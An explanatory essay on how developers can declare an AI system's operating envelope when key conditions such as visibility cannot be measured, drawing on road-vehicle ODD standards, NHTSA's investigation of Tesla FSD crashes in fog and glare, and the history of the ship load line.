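# Declaring an AI system's operating envelope when its key conditions cannot be measured

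## What is an operating envelope, and when is a condition unmeasurable?

An operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a developer claims a system works. Engineers have long written such limits for aircraft, ships and machines, and developers of AI systems now write them too, especially for automated road vehicles. The claim is useful only if people can tell whether a given case falls inside the envelope. This is often hard for AI systems because the conditions that determine whether they succeed or fail, such as poor visibility or an unusual question, may have no agreed measure.

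Suppose a household freezer's manual says that it keeps food at −18 °C in any room between 10 °C and 38 °C. Room temperature is a condition, meaning a feature of the surroundings, the input, the task or the user that can change whether the system works. The boundaries are 10 °C and 38 °C, the values at which the condition leaves the envelope. The manual's whole statement, including both the limits and the promised performance, is the declaration. Anyone with a thermometer can check it. If the food thaws in a kitchen at 25 °C, the maker was wrong, but if it thaws in a garage at 2 °C, the owner was using the freezer outside its envelope.

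### The road-vehicle definition and its uses

Standards for road vehicles call the operating envelope of an automated driving system its operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition comes from *J3016* (2021), a classification of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International. An ODD consists of the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These can include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions", the "requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics", and other conditions that the definition does not list.

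The examples that follow the definition vary in precision. One vehicle may drive only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another feature is for freeways in "fair weather", and a third requires "clearly visible lane lines". A guard at the gate could check the first vehicle's limits with a clock and a speed gun, but nobody could check "fair weather" that way.

Other fields have borrowed the idea. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version from the European aviation regulator EASA that applies nearly the same wording to a single machine-learning component. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) calls for a more general form for places without the regular structure of roads, such as people's homes.

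Designers need an ODD to know what they are building for, and testers need it to choose their tests. ISO (2023) published the international standard ISO 34503 to give ODDs a common vocabulary and format. Engineers following the standard derive test scenarios from the ODD, then compare the two to see what the tests have missed. They can sort scenarios into those inside the ODD, outside it and at its boundary. ISO also considers the outside scenarios important, because a system should not run in situations it was not designed for. The standard is also meant for users, who should learn what the system can and cannot do, and for buyers, such as a city council that could write an ODD into its order for a shuttle service.

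After a failure, the same statement helps settle who is to blame. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenODD, a format from the industry association ASAM, divides the duties. The manufacturer must supply a defined ODD, and the operator must keep the vehicle within it. *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (DGITM, 2022), from the French transport ministry, describes a similar division, in which every attribute is either inside the ODD, where the system must handle it safely, or outside it and prohibited. Regulators now rely on such statements. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026) noted the emphasis on defining the ODD in a draft UN regulation on automated driving, and *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global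 rules for fully automated driving in June 2026.

### What a metric needs

A metric is a defined quantity or scale with an agreed procedure for assigning values, so that different people get comparable results. Rainfall intensity, for example, is the rate at which water collects on a horizontal surface, in millimetres per hour. But rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so two careful observers could report different rates for the same shower unless they agree on the time and area to measure over. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification better known as PAS 1883, therefore requires anyone who states a rain limit to state that time and area too, for example as "the average in a rain gauge over one minute".

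A metric also needs a known uncertainty. Laboratories express it as a coverage interval, which IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022) describes as a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Suppose the limit is 10 mm/h and the gauge reads 9, with a standard uncertainty (roughly, a typical error) of 0.75. If errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the true rate is below the limit is about 91%.

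That calculation treats the limit as exact, but engineers found it by testing, so it is uncertain too. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024) says that discussions of ODDs give this uncertainty much less attention than errors in the reading. If the limit has a standard uncertainty of 1 mm/h and the two errors are independent, they combine to √(0.75² + 1²) = 1.25 mm/h, and the chance that the vehicle is inside its envelope drops to about 79%.

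Some metrics have no unit. The international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes properties that only sort things into categories, such as the colour of a paint sample, from ordinal quantities, which have an order but no arithmetic. IMEKO's *Overview and Rationale of VIM3* gives pain on a scale from zero to five as an example of an ordinal quantity. Four is worse than two but not twice as bad, and the step from one to two need not equal the step from three to four, so an average of such ratings can mislead. Wind speed in metres per second is a full quantity, so people can subtract and average it. Metrologists still argue about whether order alone makes a property quantitative. JCGM (2023), the committee that keeps the vocabulary, reports in a draft revision that the question has come up again.

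In a declaration, it matters more that people agree on a condition's value than that the value can be used in arithmetic. "Motorway or not" is only a category, but two people with a map will give the same answer. PAS 1883 uses categories for road type, ordered levels for snowfall, and metres per second for wind. A condition can therefore have a metric without having a unit. Problems arise when people cannot reliably agree on a condition's value, or when its values are not useful for the declaration.

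### Four ways to lack a usable metric

**A condition can be unmeasurable because nobody has defined it.** Examples include "fair weather" and, in the US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance, poor visibility. If a developer offers a chatbot for "routine" legal questions, two lawyers may disagree about whether a question is routine without either breaking a rule. An undefined condition is different from a measurable one whose limit has been left out. PAS 1883 reprints the ODD of a trial in London's Olympic Park, which allowed wind up to 15 m/s and rain up to 10 mm/h but standing water in "small depths only". Water depth can be measured with a ruler, but the ODD gave no number for it.

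**The condition is defined, but no instrument measures it.** Snowfall comes close to this for automated vehicles. Its rate is easy to define in principle, but Khastgir notes that meaningful rates are hard to measure, and that the harm may depend more on how fast snow builds up on surfaces. PAS 1883 instead grades snow by a person's judgement of how far they can see: light beyond 1 km, moderate between 0.5 and 1 km, and heavy below 0.5 km. Visibility here is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the condition that matters.

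**A tester can sometimes measure a condition that the user cannot.** The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory have instruments at their test site in Cardington, England, that measure the size of raindrops, which affects the sensors of automated vehicles. Ordinary cars don't have these instruments, so a limit on drop size would make sense in the test report but could not be applied on the road.

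**A number exists, but it does not predict performance.** Predictive validity is how well a condition's measured value predicts the system's performance. A number can be precise, easy to obtain and available to everyone, yet have very little predictive validity. For instance, software can score how far an image lies from a model's training data, but models cope with some unfamiliar inputs and fail on some familiar ones. Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Guerin and others, call the detection of unfamiliar inputs at best "a rough proxy for actual model errors".

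Fixing one of these faults can cause another. A vehicle may be able to obtain the rain rate, but radar signal loss can vary widely at the same rate. Drop size would explain much of that variation, but the vehicle cannot measure it.

### Checkable or complete

ISO 34503 keeps the number of weather parameters small. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory, whose early work fed into the standard, give two reasons. People must be able to read and manage the description, and every parameter must be measurable when and where the vehicle operates. (They add that "can be estimated by some traceable means" would be a more accurate way to put it.)

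The second requirement follows from an automated vehicle's need to detect when it is leaving its ODD and then fall back to something safe, such as stopping on the shoulder. To detect this, it must compare current conditions with the declared limits. If it cannot measure a condition while driving, it cannot respond when that condition crosses a limit, however well the developer measured it on a test track. The ISO standard's scope excludes both the monitoring requirements and the basic test procedures for these attributes.

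DGITM notes in a footnote that if descriptors must be observable, a developer can include in the ODD only what the system can detect and recognise. The developer must therefore leave out glare that the cameras cannot recognise as glare, even though it still blinds them.

If a developer drops an unmeasurable condition from the declaration, people can check every remaining line, but the system may fail while every reading is within limits. Keeping the condition identifies the real danger, but nobody can tell when it is present. For weather, dropping such conditions leaves out a lot. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory found that the current set of parameters does not fully account for the environment's effect on sensors. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls it impossible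 to enumerate every conceivable driving situation. Machine learning makes the problem worse because, as Dario and colleagues observe, developers mostly use it where nobody can specify the operating domain well.

A short, checkable declaration can include a default rule for conditions it does not list, but the rule only moves the risk of an undetectable condition from one party to another. Felske and colleagues describe two such rules in OpenODD. In restrictive mode, anything the developer has not listed is outside the ODD, and in permissive mode, anything unlisted is inside. Under the permissive rule, the developer vouches for the system in glare that the vehicle cannot recognise. Under the restrictive rule, the developer does not vouch for it there, but the vehicle still drives into the glare, and the operator, who could not detect it either, may take the blame.

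Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to use vague wording. A precise list of the hazards a system can handle reveals what its sensors can detect, which DGITM considers probably the most sensitive information a manufacturer has.

### Why nobody can refute a limit that nobody can check

A declaration has the form "if the conditions are inside the envelope, the system's failure rate will not exceed a stated limit". To refute it, a critic has to show that the system failed too often and that the conditions were inside the envelope when it did. If nobody can establish whether the conditions were inside the envelope, the developer can answer every failure by saying they were outside it. A developer could do this honestly, because after a crash in haze, for example, the crash itself looks like evidence that the haze was too thick.

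SAE International lets the automated driving system determine when brief changes, such as a stretch of faded lane lines, call for a fallback. This gives outsiders no way to predict the decision, or to repeat it afterwards to check whether it was right.

Suppose a developer claims at most one failure per 100 trips in fair weather, and the log holds 1,000 trips and 20 failures. Everyone agrees that 800 of the trips, with 4 of the failures, took place in fair weather. The other 200 trips, with 16 failures, had drizzle or a low sun. If those 200 trips count as outside the envelope, the failure rate is 4 in 800, or 0.5%, and the claim is true. If they count as inside, the rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, which is twice the claimed maximum. Nobody can settle this from the log, because the dispute is about what "fair" means. PAS 1883 provides for limits on rain rate and on the sun's height above the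 horizon. If the developer set both limits, anyone with the weather records could sort the 200 trips into those inside the envelope and those outside it.

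## What did an undefined visibility limit allow in driver assistance?

Arguments like the one over "fair weather" also arise after real crashes. Since 2024, US investigators have been examining crashes in poor visibility that involved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must supervise it and be ready to take over. It relies only on cameras, which fog, dust and a low sun can blind. The investigators have asked Tesla whether 15 public statements about FSD are accurate. None of the statements gives a visibility below which a driver should switch FSD off.

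The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order carmakers to recall unsafe vehicles, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

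Krisher (2024), in *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes*, reported that the pedestrian died in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, after a 2021 Model Y hit them. Krisher also noted that the agency's focus on what the system itself could detect was new. Its earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, had led to a recall that strengthened checks on driver attention.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then the case covered 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Electrek's trade report *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* explains that an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall, and that it usually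 takes up to 18 months. The analysis would therefore end around September 2027, and until then the defect is only alleged.

### The software that should notice when the cameras fail

Tesla's cars used to carry radar as well as cameras. When Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, it wrote software to detect when the cameras could no longer work properly, and sent it to new and existing cars. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system. It is an envelope monitor, a component that checks during use whether a system is still inside its envelope.

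The monitor has to detect when something such as glare or fog impairs the cameras and warn the driver early enough to respond. If it detects fog only a second before impact, the warning comes too late. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software "did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired camera visibility" or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. According to the NHTSA document that closed the preliminary evaluation, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it in each of those crashes.

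At 60 mph a car covers about 27 metres a second. If a driver needs two seconds to look up, understand the problem and brake, the car travels 54 metres before it starts to slow. NHTSA has not published how long the drivers in the nine crashes had to react, though it has asked Tesla for the interval between the last visibility alert and each crash.

If a monitor warns earlier by reacting to every patch of haze, it will brake or sound alerts needlessly, and drivers may learn to ignore it. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA therefore asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real cases. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Tesla may have had good reasons, such as too many false alarms,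 but a driver who is looking at the road is less likely to notice a silent yellow message.

Tesla has since changed the monitor too. It reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update the next day. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

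Tesla's analysis suggests that the update could have prevented at most three of the nine crashes, since "affected" could mean only that the driver would have had an earlier alert. Electrek treats the figure as a concession that the update would not have helped in most of the crashes. This goes a little beyond NHTSA's wording, but nothing in that wording suggests any benefit in the other six. Because all nine cases are crashes, they can't show how often the updated monitor gives a good warning on drives that end safely, and nobody has published that number. NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about both the original and the updated version.

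It is also unclear whether radar would have prevented any of the crashes. NHTSA has asked for the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it believes is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but Electrek had not seen the document, and its title alone is weak evidence. Electrek also quotes private messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. But he maintained that no such radar existed when Tesla stopped using radar, and that ordinary radar added so much noise that cameras alone would be safer.

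### How many crashes were there?

Nine is probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. In a separate inquiry, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) says that Tesla filed many crash reports several months or more after the crashes.

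An undefined condition makes this kind of gap more likely. To find fog crashes among millions of driving records, a company needs labels showing which records involve fog. If its envelope monitor supplies those labels, the search will skip the crashes where the monitor missed the fog. NHTSA has not said that Tesla's labels work this way, but it has changed its own search terms in a way that would help. In 2024 it asked for crashes where the car had detected reduced visibility or a consumer had alleged it. In 2026 it added crashes where someone identified reduced visibility in a later assessment.

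Even a complete list of crashes would not give a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far FSD has driven in fog, dust or glare. Nine crashes would be 0.9 per million miles if that distance were 10 million miles, but only 0.009 if it were a billion. NHTSA has asked for FSD's mileage by month and model but not by visibility, which Tesla could report only if it had a rule for deciding which miles count as low visibility. The public evidence therefore can't show whether FSD is better or worse in fog than a person driving unaided, though it supports the narrower finding that in particular crashes the car gave its driver little or no warning.

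### A definition that depends on the failure

NHTSA had to define reduced visibility to tell Tesla which crashes to report. Its first definition, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), covers circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as airborne obscurants or light sources, which "inhibit" the system "from properly classifying objects or the pathway ahead". NHTSA kept nearly the same definition in 2026. A footnote explains that a vehicle may be able to clear ordinary rain with wipers, darkness with headlights, and some bright light by adjusting the camera's exposure.

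This is a sensible way to find crashes, because investigators do not know in advance how much dust it takes to blind a camera. If they had asked only for crashes where visibility was below 200 metres, they would have missed a car that crashed while driving into a low sun on a clear evening. A definition based on the effect lets them collect all of these cases and look for the cause afterwards.

The same wording would be useless as a developer's limit. Suppose a developer declares that its system works except in reduced visibility, as NHTSA defines it. Its cars make 1,000 drives through fog, and on 30 of them the fog stops the system from recognising a vehicle ahead. Under that definition, visibility was reduced on those 30 drives, so they fall outside the envelope. The developer can then report no failures caused by fog inside the envelope, and could report the same if fog had caused 300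 failures.

Now suppose the developer sets the limit at a visibility of 150 metres and promises no more than one such failure per 1,000 drives. Roadside instruments show that 600 of the drives took place in visibility above the limit, and that the system failed on six of them, a rate of 1%, or ten times the promised maximum. The developer could still dispute the instrument readings or argue that 600 drives are too few, but it could no longer dismiss a failure by using the failure itself as evidence that visibility was too low.

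A limit based on the fog's effect on the system also depends on which system the car has. The same fog could be outside the envelope for a car with cameras and inside it for a car with radar, and a software update could change that for either car. A driver approaching the fog can't tell by looking whether it is within the limit. Even an honest developer could make only limited use of such a definition, because the people who need the boundary would learn where it was only after the system had failed.

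The definition is right for testing an envelope monitor. The monitor is supposed to detect trouble in the system it watches, so a fair test has to check whether that system was in trouble. NHTSA's case has moved in this direction. In 2024 the alleged defect was that FSD failed "to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility conditions". By 2026 it was that the degradation detection system failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Arguing that the fog was too thick for FSD would not help Tesla against the later allegation, because thick fog is when the driver most needs the warning. However, this approach sets no standard for how well FSD should drive in fog.

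### What NHTSA wants to know instead

Two of the 24 numbered requests in NHTSA's July 2026 letter come close to asking Tesla for a proper statement of the system's limits. They ask for performance figures that "illustrate the system's operating envelope" and a description of how the system responds as visibility gets worse.

| What NHTSA requests | What the answer would help to settle |
|---|---|
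| Greatest distances at which the hardware detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Whether the car can stop for something once it has detected it |
| Accuracy in measuring relative speed in the same four conditions | Whether the car can tell that it is closing on slower traffic |
| Known environmental parameters, such as visibility range or fog density | How bad the conditions were when those figures held |
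| Times from an obscurity coming into view to its recognition, from detection to an alert, and from an alert to disengagement | Whether the driver has time to take over |
| Conditions in which the system stays engaged, and conditions in which it hands over control | Where the boundary lies in practice |
| Conditions that the system cannot recognise | Where the driver should expect no warning |

A developer can use basic physics to turn a detection distance into an operating boundary. Suppose the cameras can detect a stationary car from 60 metres in fog of a certain density, and the system takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. From 60 mph the car needs about 87 metres to stop, so it would hit the stationary car. From 45 mph it needs about 54 metres and stops just in time. The developer could declare a maximum of 45 mph in fog of that density, ideally with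 some margin for wet roads. Anyone with a test track and a way to measure the fog could check that limit.

In its request about unrecognisable conditions, NHTSA asks Tesla to list the hazards that an ODD limited to observable conditions leaves out, such as glare that the cameras do not register as glare. The list can never be complete, because Tesla can name only the blind spots it has found through tests, crashes or reasoning. But even a partial list would show drivers where not to rely on an alert.

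NHTSA does not require numbers. If Tesla has no performance figures for fog, it may send comparable test data. If it has no such data either, it may describe how it expects performance to differ from ideal conditions and explain why. The agency also lets Tesla choose the scale of severity. It gives visibility range and fog density as examples, and fog is easier to measure because airports have done so for pilots for decades. It gives no example for glare, so Tesla could answer every question about glare without outsiders being able to tell how much glare it meant.

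All 24 answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, design changes and the radar document. The answers on distances, timing and unrecognisable conditions were still due in August and do not appear to be public.

Some of Tesla's answers to NHTSA may never become public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), sent with its answer to the agency's first letter, asked NHTSA to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity". Tesla argued that the material revealed what FSD can do in reduced visibility, and that competitors could use it to improve their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire later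 answer, so no public version of it exists. Tesla then sought the same treatment for data on 22 incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025) and on eight more (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

*The Washington Post* sued for safety records on Tesla vehicles. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that a US federal judge let the crash narratives and the software and hardware versions stay confidential, but could not conclude that NHTSA had shown that disclosing the ODD data would do harm. It seems right to treat the ODD data differently. Competitors might well learn something from a detailed account of how a system failed, but a limit that only the maker and the regulator can read doesn't help the driver who is supposed to stay within it.

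### Who keeps the car inside its envelope?

This disagreement predates the investigation. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate US agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, urged carmakers to restrict automated driving features to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that an attentive driver determines where it is acceptable to use the system, which would mean that a driver-assistance feature needs no operating envelope of its own.

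Tesla's view has some merit. Drivers of ordinary cars already judge without instruments when fog is too thick. A person supervising FSD can make the same judgment and slow down or switch the feature off. Tesla has also told drivers repeatedly that they must supervise. In a 2025 email to the company, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, noted that the owner's manuals instruct drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times.

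But a driver supervising FSD has to judge how well several cameras and a neural network are performing, not just how well they themselves can see, as in an ordinary car. The car may drive smoothly until it fails to recognise something, and sun that strikes a camera directly may be out of the driver's eyes. In its first letter to Tesla, NHTSA suggested that drivers may not know they are "responsible for selection of the operational design domain". They would also need to know which conditions the system can and cannot handle. Under Tesla's position, the driver has the duty that OpenODD places on an operator, but not the description that OpenODD requires from the manufacturer.

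Tesla's advertising made the driver's job harder. NHTSA lists one Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and another saying that it "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post whose video said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In May 2024, before the investigation began, NHTSA emailed Tesla to say that the company's posts conflicted with its own message that drivers must stay in control, and asked it to make the two consistent. NHTSA is now asking whether each statement implies more capability than the system has.

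Without a written visibility limit, Tesla could tell buyers that FSD works in all conditions and, after a crash, say that the driver should have taken over because of the conditions. If the manual had set a minimum visibility of 150 metres, Tesla would have had to withdraw the first claim, and it would have found the second much harder to make about crashes where visibility was above 150 metres. The missing limit also allowed FSD to stay engaged in dust or glare until the monitor or the driver intervened, and in these crashes neither did so in time.

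This does not prove that a published visibility limit would have prevented a crash. Tesla may have internal thresholds stricter than its advertising suggests, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether there is a defect. The driver or the software would also have to apply the limit. A driver travelling at 60 mph can't tell whether visibility in a dust cloud is 150 metres, and NHTSA suspects a failure in the software that might have judged it for them.

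## How did safe loading become a line that anyone could check?

Anyone standing on a quay can tell whether a merchant ship is within its loading limit. Each side of the ship carries a painted mark, the load line or Plimsoll line, and the ship is overloaded if the sea covers the line that applies to its voyage. Britain had a rule of thumb for safe loading by 1835 but no fixed legal line until 1890. From 1876 to 1890 the law made owners paint a line but let them choose where to put it.

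Overloading is hard to judge directly because whether a ship survives a gale depends on how strong it is, what it carries, how the crew stowed the cargo and how well the hatches keep water out. But anyone with a tape can measure freeboard, the height of the weather deck (the highest complete deck exposed to the sea) above the water.

Freeboard can indicate overloading because a floating ship displaces its own weight of water. Each extra ton of cargo sinks the ship a little deeper and reduces what Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Plimsoll line* calls reserve buoyancy, the watertight volume above the waterline. A box-shaped hull 200 feet long, 30 feet wide and 20 feet deep, with five feet of freeboard, has 30,000 cubic feet in reserve. A ton of seawater fills about 35 cubic feet, so the hull could take in roughly 860 tons of water before it sank. Every 171 tons of extra cargo lowers the deck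 by a foot, so adding 514 tons would leave two feet of freeboard and a reserve of only about 340 tons.

### Three inches per foot

In 1835 Lloyd's Register, a society that surveys and classifies ships, recommended three inches of freeboard for every foot of depth in the hold. A ship with a 20-foot hold therefore needed 60 inches, or five feet. This "Lloyd's Rule" took one measurement and one multiplication. It was also voluntary, and many owners ignored it, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What is the Plimsoll line?*

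The rule depends only on the depth of the hold. *Safety at Sea*, a 1932 newspaper column by Bosun, describes a more elaborate version that insurers in Liverpool used. They required more inches per foot for deeper ships, up to four for the deepest, and adjusted the result for the ship's age, class, superstructure and season of sailing. Bosun reports that such rules worked well enough for sailing ships, which had fairly uniform proportions, but steamers came in many more shapes.

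In 1867 the Institution of Naval Architects proposed a formula that used width and length instead. A ship up to five times as long as it was wide needed a freeboard of one-eighth of its width, plus one thirty-second of its width for each additional width of length. By this formula, a ship 32 feet wide and 160 feet long needs four feet of freeboard, and a 256-foot ship of the same width needs seven. If both ships have holds 20 feet deep, the Lloyd's Rule gives five feet for both.

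Neither formula accounts for how strongly the hull was built. In 1873, a royal commission on unseaworthy ships heard that the three-inch scale was practical enough to become law, but also that it would be unjust and would encourage light, weak ships. Lifeboat Magazine's *The Unseaworthy Ships' Commission* reports that the commissioners refused to recommend any legal line that depended on hold depth alone. They called "overloading" a relative term, since a cargo that was safe in one season could be foolhardy in another. One Liverpool witness thought a uniform load line too absurd to discuss, yet suggested marking each ship at the depth that would leave a quarter of its capacity above water. Experts settled on something close to this 12 years later.

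### A line wherever the owner liked

The commission was set up because of Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant and MP whose book *Our Seamen* accused owners of sending men to sea in rotten and overloaded ships. Glover (2020), in *Samuel Plimsoll and the 1880 Carriage of Grain Legislation*, presents him as careless with facts and credits others with solving the technical problem, but Plimsoll did force the government to act. After he shook his fist in the prime minister's face in July 1875, Parliament passed a temporary load-line law within weeks and made it permanent in 1876.

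The 1876 Act required owners to paint a disc a foot across amidships on each side of the ship, with an 18-inch horizontal line through it. The centre of the disc showed the greatest depth to which the owner "intends to load" the ship, according to Lifeboat Magazine's section-by-section account, *The Merchant Shipping Act, 1876*. When an MP asked in 1877 what rules governed the height of the mark, the minister replied that there were none. Parliament had "carefully avoided allowing Government to fix any load-lines", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

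The government had deliberately left the height of the disc to owners because it wanted them to remain responsible for a ship's safety. One shipowning MP argued in 1875 that the way to prevent overloading was to make each owner declare plainly what he meant to do. There was some sense in this, because the master had to copy the disc's position into the crew's agreement before anyone signed it, so sailors could learn how deeply the ship would be loaded. The mark also had to stay in place until the ship returned to Britain. The government had first proposed letting owners move it in foreign ports, which one shipowner called "worse than a sham", and Hansard records that MPs removed that power.

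So the declaration was public and hard to alter, but it had no connection to safety. The owner of a ship that needed five feet of freeboard under the Lloyd's Rule could paint the disc one foot below the deck, load down to it and comply with the marking law. The Board of Trade, the department in charge of shipping, could detain a ship it thought overloaded, and it sometimes detained ships that were no deeper than their own marks. Without an agreed standard, each dispute was between an official's opinion and an owner's. Glover notes that critics widely derided the owner's line as a farce and a delusion. Thomas Farrer, the Board's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee in 1880 that he had never liked it and thought it should go.

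According to a popular story, shipowners painted the line on the funnel. Lloyd's Register Foundation says that some "apparently" did so, and The Victorian Web states it as fact. *Plimsoll draws the line* (Boult, 2026) attributes the act to a single defiant master. None of these sources names the ship or a witness. The Act also makes the story doubtful, because it required the disc on the ship's sides and set a penalty of up to £100 for failing to mark the ship properly. Someone may have painted a funnel as a joke or a protest, but an owner who wanted to overload had no need to, because a mark just below the deck was lawful and worked just as well.

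### Tables and a lawful line

Benjamin Martell, the chief surveyor of Lloyd's Register, drew up a first set of freeboard tables in 1873. He then told surveyors to report how deep ships were floating in various ports, and used their reports to make tables for every type of vessel, which he submitted in January 1882. Much of his evidence was therefore a record of how people already loaded ships. He also revised the tables after discussions with shipowners and builders. A government committee under Sir Edward Reed, a former chief constructor of the navy, adapted the tables and reported unanimously in 1885.

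The committee designed its tables to give ordinary steamers a set share of reserve buoyancy for their length. Marine Review (1921) gives this share as 22% for a steamer 120 feet long, rising to 35% for one of 408 feet, with corrections for hull shape so that ships of equal length kept the same share. For types with lighter upper decks, structural strength determined the freeboard. The tables therefore covered both factors that the Lloyd's Rule had left out.

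The Board of Trade started using the tables before they were law. Its *Instructions to Surveyors* said that officers would not detain a cargo ship as overloaded if its line followed the tables and it was loaded no deeper than that line. A certificate from Lloyd's Register would count as proof. Farrer, who had wanted to abolish the owner's line, signed the instructions. They also helped owners, who could now know before loading whether an official would stop the ship.

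The *Merchant Shipping Act, 1890* (Hongkong Government Gazette) made the tables compulsory with a small change of wording. The disc had shown the depth to which the owner intended to load the ship, but now it showed the depth to which "it shall be lawful to load the ship", and its position had to follow the committee's tables. The *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894* (Irish Statute Book) added that a ship whose disc was submerged in salt water was legally unsafe and could be detained for that reason alone.

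British law now had a mark, a rule for placing it and an independent assigner to apply the rule. Having one of these did not supply the others. Under the 1876 Act a sailor could see the mark but could not tell from it whether the ship was safe. Under the Lloyd's Rule an owner could work out a safe depth, but no mark on the hull showed whether he had kept to it. If owners had applied the 1885 tables themselves, each would have been judging the strength and condition of his own ship.

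The assigner was not fully independent, because owners could choose Lloyd's Register, another approved society or a Board of Trade officer. The 1873 commission had heard that owners took their ships to whichever society offered the best terms. Published tables made it harder to shop around because a rival could repeat the calculation, and later editions added notes to make all the assigners calculate in the same way. A certificate lapsed if the owner altered the hull in a way that affected the freeboard, and the owner then had to apply for a new one. The same precaution would make sense for software updates.

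A law that requires an AI developer to declare its system's limits, but lets the developer choose the terms, repeats the arrangement of 1876, when British law required shipowners to mark a load line but let them decide where to put it. NHTSA's questions to Tesla about glare have the same weakness.

### Season, sea and fresh water

A single line would have been too strict in calm seas or too lax in rough ones. The Board of Trade's regulations of August 1890 therefore added separate lines beside the disc for fresh water, summer, winter and the North Atlantic in winter. Modern ships can carry six lines, which from the deepest permitted loading to the shallowest are for tropical fresh water, fresh water, the tropics, summer, winter and the winter North Atlantic. Together they describe an operating envelope in which the weight limit depends on the place, the season and whether the water is fresh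 or salt.

The fresh-water line corrects for the difference in density between fresh water and seawater. Fresh water is about 2.5% less dense, so a ship sinks further into it to displace the same weight. The box-shaped hull with five feet of freeboard, which draws 15 feet at sea, would float about four and a half inches deeper in a river and rise again when it reached salt water. The *Merchant Shipping (Load Lines) Act 1967* (1967) accounts for this by basing its test on whether the line would be under water if the ship were upright in the sea.

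Season and region serve as proxies for the waves a ship is likely to meet. They are crude proxies, because the North Atlantic can be calm in January and rough in July, but the officer in charge of loading and an inspector can both apply them with only a calendar and a chart. Lloyd's Register Foundation explains that a ship sailing in winter from Greenock in Scotland to Ho Chi Minh City passes through a winter zone in the Atlantic, a summer zone in the Mediterranean and then a tropical zone. The strictest limit applies first, so the ship can load only to its winter line at Greenock, even if the weather is fine that day.

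Other countries were slow to follow. Until 1930, the loading of American ships depended on the master's discretion, commercial pressure and sometimes the insurers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Load Line Legislation Affecting American Merchant Vessels* (1930). The first international load line convention came that same year. A second, in 1966, used a map to set the freeboards for different zones and seasons. Lloyd's List's *Plimsoll at 200* (2024) says that 60 nations adopted it and the number has since grown to 162.

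### The shipowners' objections

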